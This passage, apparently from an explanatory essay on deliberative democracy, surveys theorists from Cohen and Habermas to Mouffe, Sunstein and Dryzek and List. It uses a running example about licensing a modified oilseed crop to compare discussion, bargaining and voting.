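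In a later essay, *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*, Cohen claimed that his conception of democracy solves an old problem. The philosopher Fabienne Peter reconstructs his argument in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*. A majority can pass a racist law through a flawless voting procedure. Anyone who thinks that following the procedure is enough to make a law legitimate must accept this one, while anyone who rejects it seems to rely on a value that has not been democratically approved. Cohen replied that a deliberative procedure already contains this value, because it requires reasons acceptable to everyone subject to the law. Nobody can offer the victims of racial discrimination such a reason, so the procedure excludes the law without an outside standard.

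Peter thinks the difficulty returns when someone has to say what equality among the participants requires. The ministry could give everyone at its hearings the same documents and speaking time, but a farm worker who cannot follow a table of toxicology results would then be an equal in name only. Or it could pay for tutors, childcare and independent scientists so that everyone can take part effectively. It would then have to decide in advance what people need and how much to spend on it, though citizens were supposed to settle these contested questions by deliberating. Peter calls this the political egalitarian's dilemma. She sees reasons to favour the thinner kind of equality, which leaves more to discussion.

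### Habermas's two tracks

Jürgen Habermas developed a theory of legitimacy for whole societies. *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992 and in English in 1996, starts from the fact that the state enforces laws on people who disagree with them, while officials also claim that those people ought to obey. In a country with many religions and ways of life, no shared tradition can support that claim, so Habermas concluded that it has to rest on reasons citizens could accept in discussion.

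Habermas's *discourse principle* holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. A statute is therefore legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that is itself legally organised. Such a process needs rights to speak, associate and vote, as well as private liberties, because people with no protected private life could hardly form independent opinions. He therefore thought that individual rights and self-government presuppose each other.

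Habermas expected different kinds of agreement on different questions. In his terms, moral questions are about what is equally good for everyone, such as whether growers who lose their certification deserve compensation. Ethical questions are about how a particular community wants to live, such as whether a country wants to keep its small farms. Pragmatic questions are about means, such as how wide a bare strip around a field should be. Where no interest was common to all, he allowed bargaining, as long as people could justify its terms to everyone affected.

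Habermas divided public reasoning into two tracks. One is the informal public sphere, where newspapers, associations, campaigners and private citizens notice problems and argue about them. Discussion there can range freely because nobody can make a binding decision. The other track consists of parliaments, courts and other formal bodies, which turn some of these arguments into law. He observed that intellectuals, concerned citizens and dissenting professionals, rather than officials, had first raised nearly all the great issues of recent decades, including nuclear power and genetic engineering. In his view, a ministry's decision is legitimate only if arguments from the public sphere can reach the formal bodies that control the ministry.

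The model depends on those arguments reaching decision-makers. Habermas accepted that officials and powerful organisations run most everyday politics by routine, and that outsiders prevail mainly when the public senses a crisis. NPR mentions a common complaint that he idealised communication and ignored imbalances of power. That criticism applies more fairly to his early work than to the two-track model, which takes account of power but offers little remedy when a company owns the newspapers.

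### Dryzek's contest of discourses

The political theorist John Dryzek drew heavily on Habermas but trusted the state less. In *Discursive Democracy* (1990) he argued that modern institutions are built around instrumental reasoning, the search for efficient means to given ends, and that this reasoning copes badly with complex problems. He looked for alternatives in what he called discursive designs, such as the mediation of environmental disputes, where the parties reason with one another and nobody has formal authority over the rest. He also put hope in social movements that confront the state from outside.

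Dryzek developed the idea of a contest between discourses most fully in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000). For Dryzek, a discourse is a shared way of understanding some part of the world. For example, some people see a field of rapeseed as a factory floor and ask about yields, while others see it as a habitat and ask about skylarks. Each way of seeing can exclude the other's questions even if nobody lies or makes a mistake. On this account, democracy is largely a contest between such discourses in civil society. Dryzek accepted jokes, stories and rhetoric in that contest, provided they did not coerce anyone.

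The American environmental justice movement fits his account well. Campaigners against toxic waste in poor and black neighbourhoods changed an argument about how much pollution the country should tolerate into one about who has to live with it. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address the matter, although the campaigners had not won a vote or reached a consensus with the waste industry.

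### Possible agreement and actual argument

| Theorist | What makes a decision legitimate | Agreement or contest | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manin | Everyone's actual deliberation | Competing arguments, closed by a majority vote | Public debate, including debate between parties |
| Cohen | The possibility of agreement among equals | Consensus as the aim, with a vote if it fails | Parties and associations that imitate the ideal |
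| Habermas | The possible assent of all, tested in an actual lawmaking process | Agreement on moral questions, fair compromise on others | The public sphere and parliament together |
| Dryzek | Actual responsiveness to competing discourses | Contest | Civil society, often in opposition to the state |

A minister could exploit the difference between possible and actual agreement. She might conclude that all reasonable people could accept a licence with a compensation fund, and approve the crop without asking anyone. For Manin, her decision would lack legitimacy because nobody deliberated. It could still pass Cohen's test, read literally. Cohen also wanted real institutions to mirror his ideal procedure, so he would surely have objected to her method, but the test itself doesn't include that requirement.

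Saward argues that Cohen's ideal association is in effect Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and so all reason alike. Cohen's participants are already equal and committed to the common good. A single philosopher could therefore do the reasoning for all of them, and the theory would not need a public even though it makes public discussion the source of legitimacy. Cohen acknowledged how much he had idealised in a passage quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), where he wrote that he and Habermas had both stipulated away inequalities of power in order to present a model.

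A defender can say that an ideal is useful for criticising real procedures, even if none matches it. Saward answers that critics would then need to measure how far a procedure falls short, which means deciding how many people must talk, for how long, about which issues, and whether anyone must change their mind. He asks how much deliberation took place in the long queues at South Africa's first democratic election in 1994. He is right that nobody has such a scale, but people can often rank two procedures without one. For example, a hearing is further from Cohen's ideal when the seed company chooses the speakers than when it does not.

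The choice between consensus and contest also affects how much trust a result deserves. Elster would have more confidence in a decision with a minority against it than in a unanimous one, because people sometimes change their real opinions to match those around them. Dryzek's view avoids this danger but does not specify when the argument is over.

### The problem of scale

A national decision may affect forty million adults. If each spoke for one minute, in a meeting with no breaks, the meeting would last 76 years. This is a difficulty for anyone who derives legitimacy from the deliberation of all.

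Cohen denied that his ideal required a giant assembly. He wanted political parties with public funding to provide arenas for debating the common good, and he later added associations that governments might help to create. Saward objects that parties also represent sections of society, and remarks that the only party that could claim to speak for everyone would be the one in a one-party state. Associations have no electoral mandate, and their conclusions bind nobody. Saward asks why a formal and representative body should not do the deliberating if it matters so much.

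He also suspects Cohen of elitism, citing a sentence in which Cohen wonders whether well-conducted debate among elites might be the best way to realise the ideal. The suspicion is probably unfair, because the same essay defends a principle of participation. That principle, which Peter quotes, includes a strong presumption in favour of equally weighted votes and requires equal opportunities for effective influence.

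Habermas could reply more easily, because he never required everyone to deliberate in one meeting. Millions of small conversations can influence a parliament if some of their arguments reach it. In a 2001 article, Dryzek went further, proposing that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether it responds to the balance of discourses in the public sphere. There are far fewer discourses than people, so an organic grower who stays at home is still represented if others express her view well.

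But nobody has counted the discourses, and a rich lobby can make its own discourse seem more common than it is. A grower who thinks others have misrepresented her has no obvious way to correct them, whereas she could have cast her own vote. The philosopher Cristina Lafont warns more generally that nothing guarantees a commitment to deliberation will always be compatible with a commitment to democracy.

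### The vote at the end

Discussion has to stop at some point, and Elster notes that time is often shortest when the issue is most important. Cohen conceded that even under ideal conditions people may fail to agree, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. The political scientist Adam Przeworski complained that deliberative theorists "wish away the vulgar fact that under democracy deliberation ends in voting", as Saward quotes him. For Przeworski, it is the vote that authorises a government to act. If so, the cycles and manipulated agendas that worried William Riker may return once discussion gives way to voting.

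Saward asks whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without a fair vote open to all adults. A theorist who says no admits that deliberation alone cannot produce legitimacy, while one who says yes has to explain what makes the result democratic.

The better answer for a deliberative democrat is that needing a vote does not make public reasoning optional, just as needing a verdict does not make a criminal trial optional. This answer gives up the strongest reading of Cohen's test, that possible agreement is enough for legitimacy, but keeps the claim that a vote after public reasoning has more authority than the same vote without it. Cohen also claimed that people who have looked for reasons everyone could accept will tend to vote differently from people who have considered only their own wishes. This is a prediction about behaviour, so philosophical argument cannot establish it.

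Some voters take no part in the discussion. Saward reports Claus Offe's view that a government may disregard preferences that would harm the people who hold them, but not harmless ones merely because nobody deliberated about them. The farm worker who cannot explain her distrust of the crop would lose her say if officials gave weight only to considered opinions. Cohen's presumption in favour of equal votes protects her on polling day but less so beforehand, when the people who are good at giving reasons draw up the options.

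### Estlund on fairness and reasons

If consensus is out of reach, deliberative democrats might appeal to fairness instead and say that a decision is legitimate because everyone had an equal chance to speak and vote. Estlund's point about picking a citizen at random applies here too, because a coin toss between a licence and a ban would also be fair. He later argued that such methods fail because they ignore the reasons for and against each option. A reason for a licence is a reason to think that a licence would be better. So people who want the decision to depend on these reasons already assume that some answers are better than others, regardless of which one the procedure selects.

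In his 1993 article, Estlund approached the same idea by asking how deliberative politics differs from "strategic" politics. The legal scholars Frank Michelman and Cass Sunstein had contrasted the two as reason against power. Estlund objected that nobody would want to defend strategic politics on those terms. People who pursue their goals strategically also think carefully, cooperate and persuade one another, and their goals may include other people's welfare. For Estlund, the difference was that a strategic voter uses her vote to promote her ends, while a deliberative voter uses it to express a judgement on a question that has better and worse answers.

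He therefore rejected the philosopher David Gauthier's claim that the outcome of deliberative politics constitutes justice. If deciding something makes it just, the participants have no independent standard of justice to aim at. Elster had made a similar point about people who value politics for its effect on participants. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle, but only because they believed they might win.

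Estlund called his position *epistemic proceduralism*. For a decision to have authority, he required only that the procedure tend to do better than chance, and that people with any reasonable point of view could accept that it does. A particular decision can then be wrong and still binding, as a jury's verdict can. An organic grower may go on believing that the licence is a mistake and campaign against it, while accepting that the ministry had the right to grant it. Rousseau, by contrast, came close to holding that a decision has authority because it is correct, which implies that the outvoted minority ought to conclude that it was mistaken.

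A panel of experts might do much better than chance, so Estlund also had to explain why experts should not simply rule. He answered that people can reasonably disagree about who has superior political and moral judgement, so no group of experts could justify its rule to everyone. This argument is persuasive when the question is how many skylarks it is worth losing for cheaper oil, but less so when the question is how far pollen travels, because a botanist's record of accurate measurements gives growers and seed merchants the same reason to believe her.

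## Objections from self-interest, inequality and lasting conflict, 1996 to 2010

Most people who speak at a public hearing have no record like the botanist's, so listeners judge them by their job, accent and confidence, often without noticing. In the 1990s several critics argued that deliberative theorists had paid too little attention to how real people talk and what they hope to gain by it. Some wanted to repair the theory, while others wanted democrats to drop it.

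### Who speaks and who is believed

In *Against Deliberation*, the American political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) thought democrats should look for an alternative to deliberation, though she conceded that opposing it seems irrational because it looks like opposing the use of reasons. She thought people could deliberate fairly only if they already respected one another. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, quotes her complaint that this respect "is assumed, not investigated". A group without mutual respect may ignore a good argument because of who makes it, and equal speaking time does not correct that.

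Juries are a good place to test this claim. Schwartzberg observes that democratic theorists often treat the jury as a model of deliberation, partly because it brings people from different backgrounds into conversation. For *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins recorded mock juries drawn from real jury pools. Men spoke more than women, and business owners spoke more than labourers. The jurors also tended to choose business owners as foremen.

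The business owners in that study may simply have had more to say. A later experiment is more informative because it varied the conditions of the discussion. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked groups of five to agree on a principle for distributing income. Outnumbered women spoke for much less than their share of the time when the groups decided by majority rule, but this gap largely disappeared when the groups had to be unanimous. So at least part of the inequality came from the rules, which organisers can change.

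A speaker may also fail to convince people who have no prejudice against her. Myers (2012), in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation*, uses game theory to argue that people's ability to share information depends on whether their interests lie with the majority or the minority. Suppose an organic grower tells a meeting of arable farmers that she has found modified pollen 800 metres from a trial field. The farmers know she would benefit from exaggerating, so they discount her report. They would probably believe the same report from another arable farmer, who would have no reason to invent it. If only the grower has looked for the pollen, the group may never learn that it has spread that far.

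The philosopher Iris Marion Young accepted much of this diagnosis but wanted to keep deliberation. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) she distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which people take part but others disregard them. She thought that theorists who prized calm, orderly argument encouraged internal exclusion, because educated people learn to speak that way and others often don't.

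Young proposed adding three other forms of communication, which she called greeting, rhetoric and narrative. In greeting, before anyone argues, participants publicly acknowledge one another as people to whom they owe an answer. Rhetoric includes tone, images and humour. A farmer might, for example, put an empty weedkiller drum on the table. Through narrative, the farm worker who cannot explain her distrust of the crop could describe what thirty years of spraying did to the ditches. Young pointed out that women had long suffered sexual harassment at work without a name for it. They could identify the problem and demand a remedy only after telling one another what had happened to them.

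But the seed company can hire a storyteller as easily as a barrister, and a moving story may describe an unusual case. Young did not want stories to replace argument, so other people could still ask whether the ditches were typical. Sanders preferred testimony, in which people state their own perspective without having to look for common ground. Testifying is easier for the farm worker, but it gives the ministry no way to turn forty testimonies into a decision.

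Young also warned against relying on better discussion alone, because the inequalities that silence people mostly come from outside the meeting. A good chair can make sure that the farm worker finishes her story, but cannot protect her if her employer, who grows the crop, is in the audience.

### Interests and coercive power

Employers, companies and ministries have power over other people whether or not a meeting goes well. Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, made this his main objection to deliberation in *Enough of deliberation: politics is about interests and power* (1999), published in a volume of essays on Gutmann and Thompson's work.

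One argument from this premise is that bargaining is more candid than deliberation. At a hearing where only appeals to the common good count, the seed company's representative will talk about the welfare of skylarks. In a negotiation he would say what licence he wanted and what he would offer in return, so the growers could respond to his actual position.

Shapiro later argued, in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017), that rules meant to encourage deliberation tend to produce bargaining. He counts this against the rules and does not conclude that democracies should bargain more. For example, the unanimity rule that helped outnumbered women to speak is supposed to make jurors discuss the evidence until they agree. But it also gives each juror a veto, so a stubborn one with nothing better to do can hold out until the others give in and go home.

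Shapiro sees the same problem in legislatures. In 2009 several centrist Republican senators showed interest in working with the Obama administration on a cap-and-trade scheme for emissions, but withdrew when Tea Party activists threatened to run candidates against them in primaries. Shapiro thinks the British House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its real powers in 1911.

This leaves deliberative democrats with a dilemma. If a deliberative body only gives advice, Shapiro sees no clear reason for anyone to listen to it, but if it has power, people with leverage will use its rules to get what they want. He compares politicians who seek agreement to firms that agree not to compete. He would rather have two strong parties argue for rival programmes and the winner answer for the results.

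The dilemma is real, but Shapiro overstates it. The community meetings in Oregon could not decide anything, yet the commission revised its list after hearing from them. His alternative also suits only some questions, since two parties can compete over taxes or health care but are unlikely to campaign on oilseed rape.

Joshua Cohen replies to such arguments in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*. He accepts that the parties may need a rough balance of power before they will listen to reason, and that threats and open conflict are sometimes the right response to people who refuse to listen. He denies that this makes the discussion that follows only bargaining, just as a mathematician's need for coffee before she can prove a theorem does not make the coffee part of the proof.

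A reader of the blog that published the passage replied that coffee cannot bias a proof, but people who fear punishment for "not reasoning" may well change their conclusions. The reader had a point, because if the growers blockade a port until the company agrees to talk, nobody can easily tell whether the growers' arguments or the blockade led to the company's later concessions.

Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) made a larger concession in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*. The nine theorists, who included Manin, Estlund and Lafont, agreed that people may speak up for their own interests while deliberating, as long as they accept the limits of fairness and do not coerce one another. One reason is that nobody can work out what is good for everyone without knowing how each person would fare. Mansbridge adds, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in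 Deliberation*, that some conflicts between people's interests cannot be absorbed into a common good without being distorted.

The group also counted some negotiation as deliberation. In integrative negotiation, the parties look for a solution that meets both sides' needs. For example, a farmer and an organic grower might find that planting an earlier-flowering variety, by three weeks, would let the farmer grow his crop without pollinating hers. In "fully cooperative" negotiation, one side's gain may be the other's loss, but both sides disclose their real costs and look for a fair division without making threats.

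This moves the border between the discursive and interest-based conceptions. Elster had drawn it by what speakers appeal to, so that anyone who openly appealed to her own interest was bargaining, whereas Mansbridge and colleagues draw it by the means people use. A grower who says stray pollen will cost her £30,000 a year, and asks for a fair share of the compensation fund, is bargaining by Elster's definition but deliberating by theirs. A supermarket chain that threatens to boycott the oil is bargaining by either definition.

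The new border between deliberation and bargaining is harder to locate in practice. The seed company may never mention that it could move its laboratories abroad, but everyone at the table knows it. Cohen himself doubts that firms that can leave at almost no cost will accept the discipline of reasoning with workers as equals. Mansbridge and colleagues treat the absence of coercion as an ideal that real discussions can only approach, so deliberation and bargaining differ by degree.

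Defenders of the interest-based conception also want fair terms, so they now disagree with Mansbridge and colleagues mainly about who is responsible for fairness. They think the growers and the company may each press for as much as they can get, because the rules of the contest protect the other side. Mansbridge and colleagues think each side must also moderate its own demands.

### Mouffe on consensus and exclusion

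The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thought that neither aggregative nor deliberative theory could explain why people fight over politics. She wrote *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 1999) while the extreme right was gaining votes in western democracies. Aggregative theorists had modelled politics on economics, and deliberative theorists had modelled it on morality. She thought both had left out antagonism, the division of people into "us" and "them", which she believed no society could abolish.

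Mouffe's main target was Habermas, who regarded inequality, ignorance and self-interest as practical obstacles to an ideal discussion. She argued that the ideal was impossible even in principle, and drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared ideal conditions to ice without friction, on which nobody can walk. Before people can agree in their opinions, they must share a language and a way of life. A procedure only works among people whose habits support it, so it cannot be neutral. For example, officials who accept a toxicology table as evidence and dismiss an old farmer's memories as anecdote have taken sides before the discussion starts.

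Mouffe concludes that every consensus excludes someone. If a working group agrees that the issue is how modified and organic crops can safely coexist, a grower's objection to any company owning a seed no longer counts as relevant, and the others may think her unreasonable for raising it. Mouffe cites the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who criticised John Rawls for holding that people who express resentment must be prepared to show which institutions are unjust or how others have injured them. Cavell's example was Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who cannot state her grievance in terms that those around her accept because their moral consensus denies her a voice.

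Mouffe's alternative, *agonistic pluralism*, aims to turn enemies, whom one seeks to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. Adversaries share a commitment to democratic principles but disagree about what those principles mean, and Mouffe thought no argument could settle that disagreement. She thought changing sides was more like conversion than persuasion by reasons, and compared it to Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists come to accept a new paradigm, or basic framework for their field. Compromises are possible, but she regarded them as pauses in a continuing struggle. She also thought that politicians who suppress this struggle encourage people to turn to fixed identities and non-negotiable moral demands.

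This criticism was less of a problem for Dryzek than for Habermas, because Dryzek already described democracy as a contest between discourses. He replied to Mouffe in *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies* (2005), arguing that even groups whose identities clash can deliberate if they talk at some distance from where binding decisions are made and concentrate on specific needs rather than general values. The growers and the merchants may never agree on whether a seed can be property, but they might usefully discuss how a grower can keep her certificate next spring.

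Hammond defends Habermas by reinterpreting him. She argues that he meant the ideal speech situation as one element in a theory of a critical political culture, not as a blueprint for meetings. In such a culture, citizens resist all forms of domination, including those that work through what people take for granted. She notes that Habermas himself has called democratic culture "fundamentally agonal". On this reading, the owner of the seed patent would have to defend ownership itself if a grower challenged it, and nobody could declare the question closed.

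This reply defends the theory by giving up a common way of applying it. Hammond thinks Mouffe's criticism is fair when directed at people who equate deliberative democracy with well-run meetings, and she warns that a narrow practice of deliberation may harm the wider culture. Her argument offers little help to a ministry deciding what to organise in the near term.

Mouffe says that any power that has managed to impose itself must have seemed legitimate to some people, but she denies that all power is legitimate, so she needs a way to tell which power is. She could appeal to shared democratic principles, but she thinks people will always disagree about what they mean. If the excluded grower says that the working group failed to treat her as an equal, and the group says that it did, Mouffe can describe them as adversaries but cannot say which of them is right. Habermas can at least ask whether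 the grower could accept the group's reasons. Mouffe would reply that nobody can apply his test from a neutral position. That is a good reason for officials to hesitate before announcing a consensus, but it doesn't make the test useless.

### Group polarisation

Whereas Mouffe worried about agreement between opponents, Cass Sunstein, whose contrast between reason and power Estlund had criticised, worried about agreement among like-minded people. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, a working paper that he published as an article in 2002, Sunstein (1999) complained that most writers on deliberation had ignored evidence about its effects. Psychologists had repeatedly found that, after discussion, members of a group tend to move towards a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards, an effect called group polarisation. Despite the name, the group does not split, and its members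 usually end up closer together and further from everyone else.

In a typical experiment, people record their opinions privately, discuss the question in a group and then record their opinions again. Sunstein, in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, reports that researchers have found group polarization in over a dozen countries. He later ran an experiment with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and opinions within most groups became more uniform.

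The first of Sunstein's two explanations is social pressure. He cites Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People ordinarily get this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but they did so 36.8 per cent of the time when everyone else in the room, on Asch's instructions, gave the same wrong answer. A lone doubter is likely to find it even harder to hold out on a question as uncertain as the spread of pollen.

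The other explanation is that a like-minded group has a limited pool of arguments. Imagine six organic growers who each know three arguments against the crop and one in favour. If they know different arguments, the group might have nine against and two in favour. After a thorough discussion, each grower knows 4.5 arguments against the crop for every one in favour, up from three, and so has better grounds than before for opposing it. Nobody has bullied anyone or reasoned badly, but the group has heard little of what the farmers would have said.

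The pattern also affects juries. Sunstein (2007), in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, writes that jurors who want to award punitive damages will probably award more than the median juror wanted before deliberation. The film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit, is an exception to the usual tendency.

Sunstein recommends groups with mixed views because they have a wider range of arguments to draw on. He admits that deciding how mixed a group should be requires some judgement about the question under discussion. For example, the ministry would have to decide whether its panel needs someone who believes all modified food is poisonous.

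Balanced evidence probably also helps. Groups in James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls discuss briefing materials that set out competing claims. Sunstein notes that these groups do not systematically polarise, and he credits the setting. But they differ from Sunstein's groups in several ways, including their membership, so the comparison cannot show how much the materials contribute.

In *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund put like-minded Finns into groups to discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups talked freely, while others had a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions, but the rules and facilitation counteracted this tendency. One experiment on one issue cannot establish how general the effect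 is, but it suggests that like-minded groups need not polarise.

An extreme opinion may also be correct. If the growers are right about the pollen, their meeting has brought them closer to the truth. Sunstein objects that discussion among like-minded people would have strengthened the growers' opinion whether or not it was right. There is also a case for letting people who rarely speak in mixed groups meet on their own for a while. Farm workers who have compared their experiences in private may argue their case better at the hearing, even if they arrive more convinced of it than the evidence warrants.

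### The same objections to voting and bargaining

The secret ballot avoids some of the inequality that Sanders described, because a farm worker can vote without having to explain her views. But fluent and wealthy people still dominate the campaign, and they often draft the question. Turnout is also unequal. Shapiro argues that referendums give extra influence to people who feel strongly about a single issue, because they are more likely to vote. His example is Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. He says polls at the time indicated that the median voter wanted to stay.

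Inequality damages bargaining more than discussion, because bargainers need something to trade as well as the ability to speak. Shapiro observes that people can act on strong preferences only as far as their money allows, so billionaires such as Charles and David Koch can amplify theirs enormously. He concludes that democratic rules should register how many people want something, rather than how much they want it. As a warning, he cites the end of Reconstruction, the federal effort to secure the rights of freed slaves after the American Civil War. Southern whites opposed it more intensely than most voters supported it, and the government abandoned it. This example is also a reason not to give people more votes when they have more at stake, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem would recommend doing for the farmers.

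Mouffe directed her argument at aggregative theories as well as deliberative ones, but voting has the advantage of making the losers visible. When 58 per cent defeat 42 per cent, nobody has to pretend that the minority agreed. A bargain can hide its losers more completely. The seed company and the growers' association might announce a settlement that satisfies them both but leaves out the beekeepers, who had nothing to offer either side.

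Group polarisation affects voters too, since they discuss politics mainly with people like themselves before they vote. It is likely to be worse among organised interests, whose members join because they already agree. If the growers' association meets every month for a year before the talks begin, its delegates will probably arrive with harder demands than most members had at the start. The company's directors will also have been meeting, and their position may harden in the same way.

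## How discussion and voting were combined, 1992 to 2018

Majority voting can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Discussion can harden opinions or leave quiet people unheard. In the early 1990s several theorists began to argue that each method could make up for some of the other's faults if people first talked and then voted. Cohen had already allowed a vote when discussion failed to produce consensus. The later theorists added that discussion could make the vote work better even if most people kept their original favourite.

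The three models that List distinguishes differ in what comes between people's opinions and the group's decision.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Pure aggregation | Opinions → vote → decision |
| Pure deliberation | Opinions → discussion → decision |
| Mixed | Opinions → discussion → revised opinions → vote → decision |

The mixed model is worth using only if discussion changes opinions without producing consensus. Discussion rarely produces consensus, but Mackie leaned towards thinking that it hardly changes opinions either. He wrote that debate on a pending item "seldom seems to change anyone's mind", though he thought it might persuade people later or indirectly. List finds this too pessimistic. He prefers the hypothesis that people still disagree after discussion, but in a more orderly way that a majority vote can handle.

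### A change of second choice

Suppose the 99 voters whose preferences formed a cycle meet before they vote. The 33 seed merchants at first rank licensing last because of the paperwork. An official tells them that small firms may share a licence, and they confirm this in the rules. They still rank free sale first, but they now rank licensing second and a ban last.

Licensing then beats a ban by 66 to 33, with the votes of the farmers and the merchants. It beats free sale by the same margin, with the votes of the environmentalists and the farmers. If people vote sincerely, licensing wins no matter what order the chair takes the votes in. Nobody has changed their favourite, so the group is still far from consensus.

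The group's preferences are now single-peaked along a line from ban to free sale. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have such preferences, the favourite of the person in the middle wins. If the 99 voters are ordered from strictest to most permissive, the fiftieth is a farmer, who wants licensing. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that majority rule also gives people with such preferences no reason to vote insincerely. An environmentalist who pretended to favour free sale could only move the middle further from a ban.

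The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that discussion tends to produce preferences of this kind. He concluded that deliberative democracy is less vulnerable to strategic voting and arbitrary rules than a system that only adds up what people already want. He also thought a group that talks first could choose its voting rule to suit the issue. For example, the ministry's panel might use a simple majority to decide whether the crop harms bees, and a rule that counts second choices to decide which conservation projects to fund.

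Knight and Johnson (1994), in *Aggregation and Deliberation*, also suggested that discussion could protect a group from cycles. Like Coleman and Ferejohn, they separated two problems in Riker's attack on the popular will. Instability arises when a cycle leaves no winner, and ambiguity arises when different reasonable rules pick different winners.

Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles, but different voting rules can still pick different winners. Suppose 51 people rank a ban first, licensing second and free sale last, while 48 rank licensing first, free sale second and a ban last. Both rankings are single-peaked on a line from ban to licensing to free sale. The ban wins each pairwise vote by 51 to 48, but the Borda count gives licensing 147 points and the ban only 102. The group still has to choose between the two rules.

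### How discussion might ease the impossibility results

In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) made the fullest case for combining discussion and voting. They argued that the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite identify the conditions a meaningful democratic decision needs, rather than proving that such decisions are impossible. They also argued that discussion can help bring about those conditions.

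They distinguished four ways in which discussion can change opinions:

- **Informational.** People learn facts, as the merchants did about shared licences.
- **Argumentative.** People notice gaps or contradictions in their own views. An environmentalist might object to any crop that can breed with wild plants, and then learn that ordinary rapeseed does so too.
- **Reflective.** People ask which considerations are relevant and which they could defend in public. A shopper who had thought only about the price of oil might start to think about the growers.
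- **Social.** People have to deal with one another face to face, and may come to see themselves as members of a group with a shared problem.

All four bear on Arrow's condition of universal domain. If discussion makes some combinations of rankings unlikely, a rule that fails only on those may be good enough. Dryzek wrote in 2000 that "the whole point of deliberation" is to restrict the domain this way, by eliminating preferences that people cannot defend publicly. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) quotes the remark as evidence of how heavily the theory relies on public discussion.

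People who vote strategically may also talk strategically. List reviews mathematical models that treat discussion as a straw poll, in which people can share or misreport what they know before the real vote. If everyone has the same goal, they all have reason to be honest. The ministry's panel would meet this condition if every member wanted to approve the crop only when it was safe for bees and agreed on how sure they had to be. If members have different goals and know it, some may do better by lying.

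When members are unsure of one another's goals, the voting rule affects their honesty. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found in 2006 that majority rule can make it rational to tell the truth, while unanimity generally does not. Suppose approval of the crop needs every vote. A member's report then matters only if at least one other member would refuse without it and all the others would approve after hearing it. A member who wants approval therefore has a reason to exaggerate the good news, while one who wants refusal can veto the crop whatever she has said.

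In the experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, unanimity was the rule that encouraged outnumbered women to speak. A ministry might therefore have to choose between unanimity, which gets more people talking, and a rule that gives them more reason to be truthful. The conflict is less severe when speakers can produce evidence for others to check. List cites a model by Jérôme Mathis in which unanimity can then encourage honesty.

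### Aldred's criticism and van Mill's worry

In a comment published under the same title as Dryzek and List's article, the economist Jonathan Aldred (2004) agreed that much of the conflict between voting theory and deliberative democracy was illusory, but objected to their treatment of two of Arrow's conditions, universal domain and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to List, one of Aldred's complaints was that single-peakedness is too demanding, because the positions on many issues can't be arranged along one line. The crop is an example, since people disagree about wildlife, the price of oil and who should own seeds, and it is hard to predict someone's view on one of these from their view on another.

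In their reply, Dryzek and List (2004) conceded that Aldred had found an ambiguity in what they wrote about independence. But they resisted his overall account of the reconciliation, which they thought would give deliberative democrats "a bad excuse" to ignore social choice theory.

List later answered the complaint about one line by pointing out that majorities can avoid cycles under a weaker condition. Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that it is enough for every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Suppose everyone ranks free sale either first or last of three options. Free sale then beats both of the others or loses to both, so there can be no cycle, even if people's reasons have nothing in common.

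This answer weakens Aldred's objection but does not remove it. List admits that theorists have concentrated on single-peakedness partly because they can see how discussion might produce it. It is harder to explain why discussion would lead everyone to rank free sale either first or last.

In 1996 the political scientist David van Mill raised the possibility that discussion will not produce order. If people are free to say what they like and draw their own conclusions, discussion may leave a cycle in their preferences, or even create one. Suppose the merchants had ranked licensing second from the start, and a speaker then proved to them that each licence would cost a small firm £40,000 a year. They might well come to prefer a ban on the crop to licensing. The voters would be better informed, but their preferences would form the original cycle.

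The chair could prevent this by ruling discussion of licence costs out of order, but then the stable result would depend on keeping relevant facts from the voters. Van Mill saw this as a general dilemma. He wrote that very open participation may not bring stability, but with "too little … we end up with an overly constrained system".

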